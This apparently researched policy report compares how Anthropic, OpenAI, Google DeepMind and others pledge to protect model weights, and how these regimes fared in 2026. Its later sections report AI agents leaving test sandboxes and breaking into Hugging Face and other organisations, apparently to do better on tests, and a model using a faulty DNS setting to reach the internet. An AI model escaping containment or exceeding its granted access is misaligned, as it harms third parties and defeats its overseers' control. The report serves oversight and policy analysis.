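Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are separate from RAND's similarly named security levels. ASL-2 security was meant to stop most opportunistic thieves, and ASL-3 security, which Anthropic put into effect in May 2025, was meant to stop more capable ones.

### Which attackers the ASL-3 standard covers

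Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required ASL-3 security for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. To meet the standard, the company had to be highly protected against most attempts to steal the models' weights.

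The standard covered attacks by activist hackers, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, Anthropic's own employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excluded state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, for instance with new attack methods or by compromising an insider. It also excluded about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can exploit zero-days.

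Anthropic justified these exclusions by arguing that a model at this level should not add much to what such attackers can already do. The argument is reasonable for weapons, since a capable state has its own weapons scientists, but weaker for a state that wants the model in order to catch up in AI, the motive The Cipher Brief attributes to China.

Anthropic narrowed the standard's coverage of employees just before the standard took effect. Version 2.2 of the policy, in force from 14 May 2025, divides insiders into two groups. A "basic" insider has no access to the systems that process weights, while a "sophisticated" insider has standing access or can request temporary access. The standard covers only basic insiders, so it leaves out the employees best placed to steal the weights. Before that month, the policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

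The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the company's reasons. Anthropic says the danger from weapons comes from many people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards) than through theft. Few employees could steal a model, so they add little to the risk. Anthropic also says the danger from automated research generally comes from AI systems sabotaging work inside the company, which does not depend on theft.

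This reasoning works if a thief keeps the copy private, but a single employee who posted the weights online would give everyone an unguarded model at once, which is the outcome Anthropic fears from jailbreaks. The small number of possible thieves is reassuring only if each is very unlikely to leak the weights, and Anthropic does not argue that in the changelog. The exclusion also means that a company could meet the ASL-3 standard and still fall short of SL3, because RAND's class OC3 includes an insider with access to sensitive systems.

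### The controls Anthropic has named

Anthropic activated the ASL-3 standard as a precaution when it launched Claude Opus 4, because it had not yet determined whether the model needed those protections. In a report on the activation, the company counted more than 100 new controls and described several.

- **Two-person approval.** An employee who needs access to the weights logs in with a physical security key, gives a reason and obtains a second person's authorisation. The permission expires automatically.
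- **Limits on outgoing data.** The company restricts how fast data can leave the environments that hold weights, and its systems can block unusual traffic. It called these controls "preliminary" and hoped to lower the limits until a thief who had already broken in could hardly remove the weights unnoticed.
- **Approved software only.** Staff devices run only programs on an approved list, which blocks simpler malware.
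- **Checks on code changes.** For code that involves weights or security systems, some changes need additional reviewers, and every change carries a cryptographic signature showing who made it.
- **Decoys.** Fake targets inside the network reveal an intruder who touches them.
- **Equivalent controls at partners.** Companies that host the models must have similar protections, including access logs and defences against insiders.

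In an earlier, non-binding list from October 2024, Anthropic (2026) went further. It said it planned to use fake model weights as decoys, sweep its premises for listening devices, and build research tools that do not give staff direct access to weights. Such tools would make it easier for a developer to follow the NSA's advice on limiting access.

Two-person approval also offers some protection against the employees whom the standard excludes, so Anthropic's defences cover more attackers than it promises to stop. According to the activation report, Anthropic still planned to reduce exceptions to its own controls and ways round them. It had expected to need 5% to 10% of its employees in security and related work, and had 5.2% by its own count.

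### What the 2026 rewrite changed

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. The latest version appears to be 3.4, in force since 8 July. Anthropic now separates plans it expects to carry out whatever other companies do from recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not commit to following alone. The table compares the two versions, although they define some capability thresholds differently.

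| Situation | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| A model can help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 security, aimed at non-state attackers | Anthropic will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections |
| A model gives major help to expert weapons teams | ASL-4 security expected, with details to follow | Anthropic will apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses; it recommends roughly SL4 security for the industry |
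| A model dramatically speeds up AI research | At least ASL-4 security, which would stop theft by states | Anthropic will complete research projects on extreme security and monitor its AI development closely; it recommends roughly SL4 security for the industry |
| The required security is not ready | Temporary substitutes; failing those, delete the weights. Pause training of equally capable models | Delay only in two competitive situations |

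Anthropic's main remaining unilateral pledge on weight security is to keep protections at least as strong as its present ones. It no longer commits to stopping any particular class of attacker. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, Anthropic (2026) says it hopes to remain highly protected against most thieves but cannot guarantee a specific level of effectiveness against future ones. As AI makes attackers more capable, the weights could become easier to steal even if Anthropic keeps this pledge.

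Anthropic now treats protection against states as a recommendation. It advises the industry to reach roughly SL4 once models can replace rare weapons specialists or automate AI research. The exact level depends on the strongest plausible attackers not bound by a credible safety regime, so developers inside such a regime would not have to defend against theft by one another. For models that can automate AI research, it also recommends that companies be able to withstand the insiders whom ASL-3 excludes, meaning malicious employees with the greatest possible access, including the chief executive.

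The roadmap fills part of the gap with dated goals, which Anthropic describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. One group, called "moonshot" projects, is meant to prepare the company for a time when it may face the world's best-resourced attackers (Anthropic, 2026). In May 2026 the company moved the deadline for the first phase from 15 May to 30 September to concentrate on more immediate security work. It also said it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years.

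By October Anthropic considered the first phase broadly achieved. It had built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security and run work in them to see how much they would reduce productivity. It had not concentrated on providing equivalent physical security. The company now plans to move some systems that run finished models into isolated environments "in the near future". This is a cautious step towards the SL5 Task Force's draft, which calls for an isolated network that Anthropic had recently doubted it could build in time.

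A second goal is to complete a strong majority of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. In October Anthropic added the physical security of data centres to the list, as it builds more of its own. The deadline is late by the company's own estimates. Anthropic thinks its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, the point at which it recommends roughly SL4 for everyone. Anthropic does not include this goal in its examples of what it expects to finish by then, and its public roadmap gives no date for SL4.

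### What became of the promise to pause

Under version 2.2, Anthropic would not train a model as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security until that security was in place. It monitored models during training so that it could stop in time. If it could not protect an existing model even with temporary measures, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network, it would delete the weights. Anthropic thought it would rarely need to do this, because temporary measures were available.

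The promise was due to become more demanding. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do all the work of an entry-level researcher, but noted that the system cards (published safety reports) for that model and Claude Opus 4.5 had described this as increasingly difficult to rule out. Crossing that threshold would have required ASL-3 security, which the company already had, and a written case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. The next threshold, dramatic acceleration of research, would have required security against state attackers, which no developer was known to have.

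Version 3.4 commits Anthropic to delay in two situations involving "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that same case. It will then delay until its protections match or exceed theirs.

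Neither situation covers a close race in which some competitors are careless, which is probably the most likely case. In that case, the company says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. A change in July also narrowed the threshold. It would not count as crossed if AI tools sped up research but other factors slowed overall progress by as much.

Anthropic can still choose to stop, and has done so. In April 2026 it froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments (tasks that models train on by trial and error) for about a month, and after the July incidents it paused the riskier ones for several weeks. Neither pause depended on a competitor or concerned theft.

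### Objections to the rewrite

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objects that the change from version 2.2 to 3.0 broke promises that many people had relied on in important decisions. Someone might have joined the company, or held back criticism of it, because it had said it would stop. He still expects the new policy to somewhat influence what Anthropic does, but describes its basic design principle as flexibility.

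Anthropic replies that under the old policy it promised to make its own models safe regardless of what other developers did. It argues that if it paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. It acknowledges that this has not happened yet but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

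The reply is stronger on pausing than on weight security, because a company that pauses alone may lose ground, while good security protects its weights from theft whatever its competitors do. A state that finds Anthropic's weights too hard to steal can steal a similar model elsewhere. But it would still have to find one as good, so a leading developer's security is very valuable even if no other developer matches it.

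Under the old policy, though, Anthropic's promise of SL4-like security also committed it to pause if that security was late, and building such security takes years. Anthropic could have set a firm date for protection against states without promising to pause if it missed the date. Its roadmap does something similar for smaller improvements. The essay by METR's former collaborator offers some support for such dates, since its author thought that even imperfect commitments would work if falling short was embarrassing. But missing a date is less embarrassing if a company can call it a goal and move it, as Anthropic did in May.

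### The documents for California and the EU

Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 on 19 December 2025 and was the first major AI company to do so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic says the framework covers how it protects weights and responds to safety incidents. It also says much of the framework reflects practices it has followed for years, which suggests that the framework adds few new controls.

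The framework mainly adds legal force, because SB 53 makes its promises enforceable. The Responsible Scaling Policy does not bind Anthropic in this way, and Anthropic says it handles legal requirements that go beyond the policy in separate documents. So the February rewrite of the policy did not by itself reduce what California can enforce. However, the state's ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk could still apply to claims in the policy or the roadmap.

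Anthropic signed the EU's Code after announcing in 2025 that it intended to. It does not appear to have published a document specifically for the Code. The Code counts employees who can access the weights as insiders, but the ASL-3 standard exempts them, so a Security Goal copied from that standard would be too narrow. Anthropic may well have given the AI Office a broader goal, since it already has controls on such employees. Outsiders cannot check, because the Code does not require companies to publish the goal.

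In a June proposal to policymakers, Anthropic (2026) counts any unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident. This is stricter than the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which count a theft only if someone dies or is injured.

### Security in practice in 2026

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), posted on 31 August, describes a company-wide security drive that began in early April. Anthropic had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, because Claude Mythos Preview was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers and Anthropic's staff were using AI agents on a scale that older monitoring could not handle. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, some researchers switched to security or safeguards, and product teams stopped work on most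 new features. Most teams had finished by early summer.

For weights, the most relevant changes are these:

- fewer human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data
- computing clusters that block all outbound traffic by default
- internal services that verify each other's identity before communicating
- better monitoring of individual machines, so that unusual behaviour shows up as it happens.

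Blocking traffic by default is stronger than the preliminary speed limits of 2025, because a program needs permission before it can send anything out. The first change also shows a delay. In October 2024 Anthropic planned to remove persistent, high-privilege access to weights altogether, but 18 months later it was still reducing the number of accounts with that access. The post gives no figure for how many remain.

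In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during outside tests. It then introduced measures that could also make it harder for a model to copy itself out. A classifier (an automated filter) now monitors tests of the company's models and blocks attempts to escape the test environment before they run. The company moved its high-risk internal hacking tests to stronger isolation and asked outside testers to seal their environments from the internet by default, check the seal before each evaluation, and monitor each run live.

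Anthropic says its own internal security did not contribute to the July incidents, because a third party had left internet access open by mistake. Anthropic's own check of recent internal tests that used its sandbox tools found no model that had broken out to reach outside systems, though some had made use of faulty settings. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress, pointed out in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest incident had gone undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic concedes part of the criticism in its post, saying that it generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation records, after the tests had finished.

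Anthropic's Risk Report of 14 August 2026 discloses another gap between policy and practice. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters introduced in May 2025 did not run on those chats for about eleven months. The filters limit how people use a model and do not protect its weights, but they belong to the same ASL-3 package. Outsiders learned of the failure because Anthropic published it, which counts in favour of the new reports. It also means that anyone judging the weight controls depends on the company finding its own mistakes.

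### Outside review

In 2025 Anthropic reported that outside auditors had examined the initial design of its ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements. The audit findings do not appear to be public. Anthropic also held several general security certifications, including ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Such certificates show that a company runs an orderly security programme, but not whether a criminal group could steal the weights.

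Under version 2.2, Anthropic expected independent checks of the threat analysis, sample audits of the controls, and simulated attacks by leading experts. Version 3.4 has no equivalent list for security. Instead, Anthropic will commission a third party about once a year to check whether the company followed the policy's main procedures, but not to judge the results.

A full outside review of a Risk Report is mandatory only when the report covers a highly capable model and its redactions are significant, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, asks for one. Reviewers must have no financial ties to Anthropic, receive a nearly complete copy and may publish their disagreements. These terms are strong, but Anthropic requires reviewers to have expertise in testing models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, and does not require the different skills needed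 to check a data centre's defences.

In August Anthropic said it planned to work with METR on an independent review of the incidents involving its models. It has also committed to placing independent evaluators inside the company, with deeper access to models and internal information than outside testers usually get. It set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support such access. Neither plan, as Anthropic describes it, specifically includes an inspection of how the company stores its weights.

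## OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's pledges on weight security

OpenAI and Google DeepMind still link a model's security to what it can do, as Anthropic did before its 2026 rewrite. OpenAI lists controls without specifying which attackers they should stop. Google DeepMind gives each dangerous capability a security level on RAND's scale, and each level implies a kind of attacker to stop, but these levels are only recommendations.

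### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and sets two thresholds for each. The latest public version appears to be version 2, dated 15 April 2025.

| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention |
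| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful software flaws automatically | Finds and exploits zero-days in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal |
| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as a good mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Fully automates AI research, or speeds it up about fivefold for several months |

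OpenAI requires security controls during development for any model that reaches High in any category. Most of its other safeguards, such as monitoring users, only have to be ready before release. For self-improvement, the security controls are the only safeguards the company specifically requires at High.

At the Critical level, OpenAI commits to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a "Critical standard". Those safeguards must then sufficiently reduce the risk during development. Anthropic made a similar promise to pause, which it gave up in February 2026. Anthropic had said that its next level of security would aim to stop theft by states, but OpenAI did not define its standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, pointed out that the company had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities.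 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

OpenAI may also relax its own requirements in a category if another developer releases a High or Critical model in that category without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and share information to show that they are. The clause refers to "safeguards", which elsewhere in the framework include security controls, so it probably covers weight security too.

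OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do about each model, but the chief executive or someone he designates makes the decision and can accept any remaining risk. A board committee can review that decision, and the full board can reverse it.

### The controls on OpenAI's list

Under the framework, security at the High level has to protect against "external and internal adversaries". OpenAI does not specify how many people these adversaries have, what they can spend or whether they work for a state, and it does not use RAND's levels. The required practices include:

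- written threat models that map how attackers could reach or misuse a model, with regular updates
- several layers of defence, including data-centre security, separated networks and encryption
- access only for staff whose jobs require it, with multi-factor login, managed devices and logs
- approval by more than one person for changes to critical infrastructure
- vetting of suppliers and outside software
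- staff on call around the clock, simulated attacks and bug bounties
- regular audits by third parties.

The list includes a review of suppliers, which the EU Code's Appendix 4 lacks. It omits confidential computing and a limit on how fast data can leave, two of the controls that RAND introduces at SL4. OpenAI says it "may" require extra approval for access to a model, whereas Anthropic described two-person approval for weights as already in place.

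The words "model weights" do not appear in the list. In the first version of the framework, from December 2023, OpenAI stated the purpose more directly, promising to tailor its security to "high" and "critical" models "to prevent model exfiltration". The measures on the current list would make theft harder, but most of them could appear in the security policy of any large software company.

It is also unclear how firmly the list binds OpenAI. The company introduces the practices with "We will require", but they are in an appendix that it describes as illustrative and not definitive. The specific promise should probably prevail over the general disclaimer, but OpenAI could still cite the disclaimer if it wanted to drop one of the practices.

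### The version for California and the EU

OpenAI's most specific published promises about weights are in a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026. It serves as the company's framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its safety framework under the EU's Code. When announcing it, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

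The security section follows four of the five groups in the Code's Appendix 4. OpenAI encrypts unreleased weights in storage and in transit, monitors them continuously, and protects access with multi-factor login, approval by several people and detailed logs. It controls and inspects the buildings that house the weights. Only authorised staff can reach the weights through software, which limits the rate of access. OpenAI screens employees and contractors, watches for unusual activity, and runs models in sandboxes that restrict outgoing connections by default.

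These promises are firmer than the ones in the Preparedness Framework and have more legal force, because SB 53 requires OpenAI to comply with them. California could, for example, ask whether more than one person really approves access to the weights. But OpenAI presents the controls as a non-exhaustive list of "appropriate" measures and gives no numbers, so it would be hard to prove that a limit was too loose or a review too infrequent. The list does not include confidential computing, which the Code calls for "as appropriate".

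OpenAI does not name the attackers its security is meant to stop in this document either. It must name them in the Security Goal it gives the AI Office, but that goal can stay private. The document defines three tiers of risk for hacking, weapons and loss of control, but lists the same security controls for every tier. Under that list, a model that can find zero-days unaided needs no better protection than one that can barely help a hacker. The full framework that OpenAI sends to the AI Office may set different controls for different tiers, since the Code requires each signatory to outline the security measures for each tier.

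### Astra and the missing Critical standard

OpenAI had to apply the Critical rule for the first time in 2026. In early August it announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in GPT-6 Astra, which was still in development. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had begun to tighten security during Astra's development, including isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, better monitoring, and "enhanced protection and encryption of model weights". It paused work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements.

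On 1 September OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating. *Path to Astra* describes it as the first model the company had designated Critical, because with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. By then OpenAI had also paused certain frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks to harden its training infrastructure.

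The public descriptions of Astra's security list several controls but not how strong they are. "Enhanced" encryption could mean confidential computing or merely stricter handling of the keys. OpenAI does not appear to have said which attackers the controls now prevent from stealing the model. A hostile intelligence service would obviously want a model that finds zero-days on its own.

It is hard to tell whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt. It acted before it was sure of the rating, and its pauses were a real sacrifice. But they covered only some of the work, and the framework requires a complete halt until the company has specified a Critical standard. If the stricter requirements of August were that standard, OpenAI's own rules allowed it to continue any work that met them. Outsiders cannot check this reading because the framework does not require the company to publish the standard.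 OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before reaching Critical, but it did not do so, at least publicly.

### The changes announced after July

OpenAI announced the rewrite on 18 August, a month after its models attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave that incident and the early evidence about Astra as the two reasons for urgency. The company was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run.

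OpenAI planned to monitor models throughout development, build in security and alignment measures earlier, and apply tougher safeguards as it expands the later stages of training, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* also reports tighter sandboxes, network access and permissions across its research systems. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the extra computing cost of the new monitoring at about 20%.

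On 28 September OpenAI published early guidelines for "safety cases", which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a training run is acceptably safe. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and says it is working on a framework to codify the practices, so they were not yet rules.

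OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes its safeguards from training to release. A Chinese press summary, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, reports that frontier models now train without a live internet connection, behind several layers of isolation, including virtual machines and separate network boundaries. A system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI built it into the infrastructure that runs the models, so each research project doesn't need its own off switch.

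Most of these measures aim to contain a model that misbehaves. They also help to protect the weights, since a model without an internet connection cannot easily send out a copy of itself, and a human intruder would face the same closed network. They do much less against an employee with legitimate access or a spy in the data centre. The protection loosens after training. According to IT之家, staff may give models that OpenAI uses internally broader access to the internet, Slack, source code and internal infrastructure, and the company then relies more on alignment and live monitoring.

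As of December 2026, the rewritten Preparedness Framework does not appear to be public. SB 53 requires a developer to publish material changes to its frontier framework within 30 days, but OpenAI designated its Frontier Governance Framework as that document. The deadline therefore would not apply if OpenAI revised the Preparedness Framework, including the Critical standard.

### How Google ties capabilities to RAND's levels

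Google DeepMind (2025) added recommended security levels to the second version of its policy in February 2025. The latest version appears to be 3.1, from 17 April 2026. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "Critical Capability Levels", the points at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards, and recommends a minimum level of security for each.

| Critical capability | Recommended level | Google's reason |
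|---|---|---|
| Helps people with low to medium resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | SL2+ | Such people are unlikely to be able to steal weights as OC3 groups could |
| Gives enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to cause severe harm | SL2+ | States may want the model, but automated defences and adaptation by society limit the damage |
| Manipulates beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, at a severe scale (exploratory) | SL2+ | Harm would come more slowly, and society can defend itself |
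| Has substantially accelerated AI progress | SL3 | A thief could use the model to reach more powerful ones, although much of the gain comes from the systems around it |
| Can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | SL4 | A thief with enough computers could quickly reach far more dangerous capabilities |

SL2+, Google's own addition to the scale, extends RAND's SL2 with measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Examples include dedicated insider-risk staff, background checks, checks for tampering with training data, sandboxes for untrusted material, and simulated attacks by well-equipped opponents. Several of these measures also appear in the EU Code's Appendix 4, and the Code requires every Security Goal to cover the same two groups of attackers. Google had signed the Code the year before and probably had it in mind.

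Google's SL2+ doesn't fully match the Code's minimum. The outside attackers that the Code requires developers to protect against, at a minimum, are about as strong as RAND's OC3, which RAND expects only an SL3 system to stop. Google designed SL2+ to "address risks" from such groups, which is less than stopping them. It chose SL2+ for weapons models because it considers the people who would benefit most from them weaker than OC3. That reasoning leaves out a criminal group that steals a model to sell it to those people. In its Model Report, Google would have to explain to the AI Office how SL2+ meets the Code's minimum or show that its security in practice goes beyond SL2+.

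Google also treats hacking differently from OpenAI. It has only one critical level for cyberattacks, so a model with Astra's abilities would call for SL2+, the same level as a much weaker model that had just crossed the threshold. Google accepts that states might want such a model but thinks the benefits of stronger security would probably not justify the harm to innovation. This argument depends on defenders adapting faster than the thief can use the model, which is less convincing for a model that finds unknown flaws by itself, because defenders would need time to find and patch the same flaws.

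Google follows the goals of RAND's security levels but does not adopt RAND's lists of controls. For SL3, it mentions measures that prevent anyone from gaining access alone and that stop data from leaving. For SL4, it adds isolation of the weights and better data-centre security. It says only that the levels "may include" these measures, which it expects to evolve. This avoids treating a completed checklist as proof that a system can stop an attacker, but it leaves an outside auditor with no fixed list to check.

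In April, Google added thresholds below its critical levels for risks that are significant but not severe, with no recommended RAND level. For a model with enough stealth and awareness of its surroundings to undermine human control, Google requires only security that it judges adequate. Google says its security measures also protect against a model copying itself out of the company's systems, but acknowledges that RAND's scale was not designed for that case.

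### Recommendations that depend on other developers

The pairings are recommendations to the whole industry, and Google does not promise to follow them in every case. An outside summary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the company as committing to the higher standard for misuse risks. This overstates the text. A Google model that has reached a critical capability can go on to further development or release in any of three ways, as far as security is concerned:

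- its weights have the recommended level of protection
- Google otherwise judges the protection adequate, for instance because it matches or exceeds what similar models have elsewhere
- Google judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

The second route could cancel the effect of the first. Suppose one of Google's models could automate the work of any of its research teams, and the company had reached only SL3. If its competitors' best models also had SL3 protection, Google could call its own protection adequate because it matched theirs. Any competitor with the same rule could point to Google, and nobody would have to reach SL4. OpenAI's clause on competitors is stricter, because it requires OpenAI to keep its protection stronger than the less careful developer's.

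Google acknowledges this dependence, saying it believes the recommendations "will only be effective if the entire frontier AI field applies them" and would otherwise have limited social value. It repeats this condition for SL4. Like Anthropic's argument for not acting alone, this one is weaker for a company that is clearly ahead, because a thief could not get an equally good model elsewhere.

Google's framework may understate the company's actual security. Google says its protection may commonly exceed the recommended minimum, and it has long had to defend its email and cloud services against attacks by states. But this experience is not a commitment about model weights, and Google can revise the recommended levels if its view of the risks changes.

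### Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral

Other developers have published less about weight theft. The table shows only whether the policies that four of them issued in 2025 name an attacker, a control or a security level. Large American developers have since had to publish frameworks under SB 53, and those may be more specific.

| Developer | Attacker to keep out | Controls for weights | Security level |
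|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | None specified | Access limited to a small group, with general protection against hacking and theft | None |
| xAI | A motivated non-state attacker | General security standards | None |
| Microsoft | Most cybercrime groups, and insiders | Restricted access, layered defences, simulated attacks; probably physical limits on outgoing data at the highest risk tier | Its own risk tiers, without RAND's numbers |
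| Amazon | None specified | Encryption, isolated computing environments, strong login controls | None |
| Mistral | No comparable public policy apparent | No comparable public policy apparent | No comparable public policy apparent |

Microsoft's wording is the most useful of these because it links its controls to a type of attacker. Its target for high-risk models is close to RAND's SL3, and its physical limit on outgoing data would be an SL4 control. xAI sets a target but says little about how to reach it, while Amazon mostly describes controls and says little about its target. Mistral signed the EU's Code, so it must give the AI Office a safety framework for any model in the systemic-risk category, whether or not it publishes one.

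### What can be checked from outside

In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) matched passages from the public documents of more than a dozen developers to the safety and security measures in the Code's third draft. For most measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies. This suggests that the drafters were mainly asking for things that some companies already claimed to do. Stelling and colleagues state that their report does not indicate legal compliance, and a matching passage does not show that the control exists or works.

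Certificates are a little stronger because an outsider has examined the company. OpenAI reports ISO 27001 certification and SOC 2 Type II audits, in which an auditor tests whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. But the auditor tests the controls the company has described against general data-security criteria, so the results have the same limits as Anthropic's certificates.

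In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI also pledged to publish summaries of findings and key figures from its security audits. A summary covering the model weights could show, for instance, how many people have access to them and how often simulated attackers reached them. OpenAI does not appear to have published such a summary.

In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with a different group of outsiders, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. They will examine, among other things, whether models secretly work against their developers and whether monitoring would catch them. None of the work ITPro describes covers how the weights are stored. The evaluators may receive model checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights, along with source code and training data. Like the evaluators the EU Code provides for,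 they improve outside scrutiny of the models but also add to the number of people the company has to vet.

The clearest evidence of gaps between pledge and practice comes from OpenAI's own disclosures. In its October policy paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company acknowledged that during internal hacking tests its models got round the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of its research infrastructure. Only weeks before the July attack, OpenAI had described its models as sandboxed, with restricted outgoing connections, in its document for California and the EU. Having sandboxes might satisfy that promise on paper, but they did not contain the models.

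OpenAI's controls failed a second time on 20 September, after the company had tightened them. A model in training exploited a faulty setting in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and gained limited internet access. According to IT之家, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Nothing in this account suggests that weights left the company, and a DNS connection would be a slow way to move terabytes of data. The failure is still relevant to weight security because the same closed network is supposed to prevent theft.

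Neither incident shows that OpenAI's security is worse than its competitors', because a company that looks harder for failures and publishes them will appear to have more of them. But California's attorney general claims, according to ITPro, that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" at the company. That remains an allegation in a lawsuit, and it concerns the behaviour of models more than the theft of weights.

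Outsiders can check less about weight security at Google than at OpenAI. Google says its security infrastructure undergoes penetration testing, in which specialists try to break in, but its framework does not commit it to an independent review of weight security or a public summary of the results. Google's own governance bodies review at least once a year whether the company has followed the framework. If a model with a critical capability poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google aims to share relevant information with governments, but it sets no deadline and does not commit to telling the public. As a signatory of the EU's Code, Google would have to report a theft of its weights to the AI Office within five days, but the public might not be told.

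## How the regimes responded to the unauthorised intrusions by AI agents in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had entered the systems of three organisations during security tests. Neither company had intended the intrusions. Regulators therefore had to deal with models that had gone beyond their tasks, using rules written mostly with human thieves in mind.

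### What happened and whether weights were at risk

The attack on Hugging Face began on 9 July, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents left the test environment and attacked Hugging Face's servers, apparently to do better on the test. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that there were more than 700 agents.

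Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous agent had attacked it and that it had told law enforcement, but did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 21 July OpenAI identified its own models as the source. The models had carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend and compromised part of the infrastructure that runs Hugging Face's service, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

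Anthropic then checked more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases. In September, Google announced that a Gemini model had also entered three companies' systems during a security test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

None of these accounts describes a theft of weights. Hugging Face was a worrying target because some customers keep private models there, but Hardwareluxx reports that the attack did not affect other customers' models or datasets. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an AI-generated summary, says that nobody stole customer data.

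OpenAI's own weights may have been at greater risk in a different set of tests. The company acknowledged in October that its models had compromised parts of its research infrastructure during those tests, but it does not appear to have said whether those parts held weights. The July attack is still relevant to weight security, because agents that can break into one company's live systems could also help a thief break into a developer's.

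### What the companies reported to the AI Office

OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed the Commission by 31 July, according to a Reuters report carried by The Financial Express, a Bangladeshi newspaper. OpenAI also notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the AI Act, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. As a signatory of the Code, OpenAI had five days to report the attack after learning that its models were involved. Its deadline was therefore 26 July at the latest, but the date of its notification does not appear to be public.

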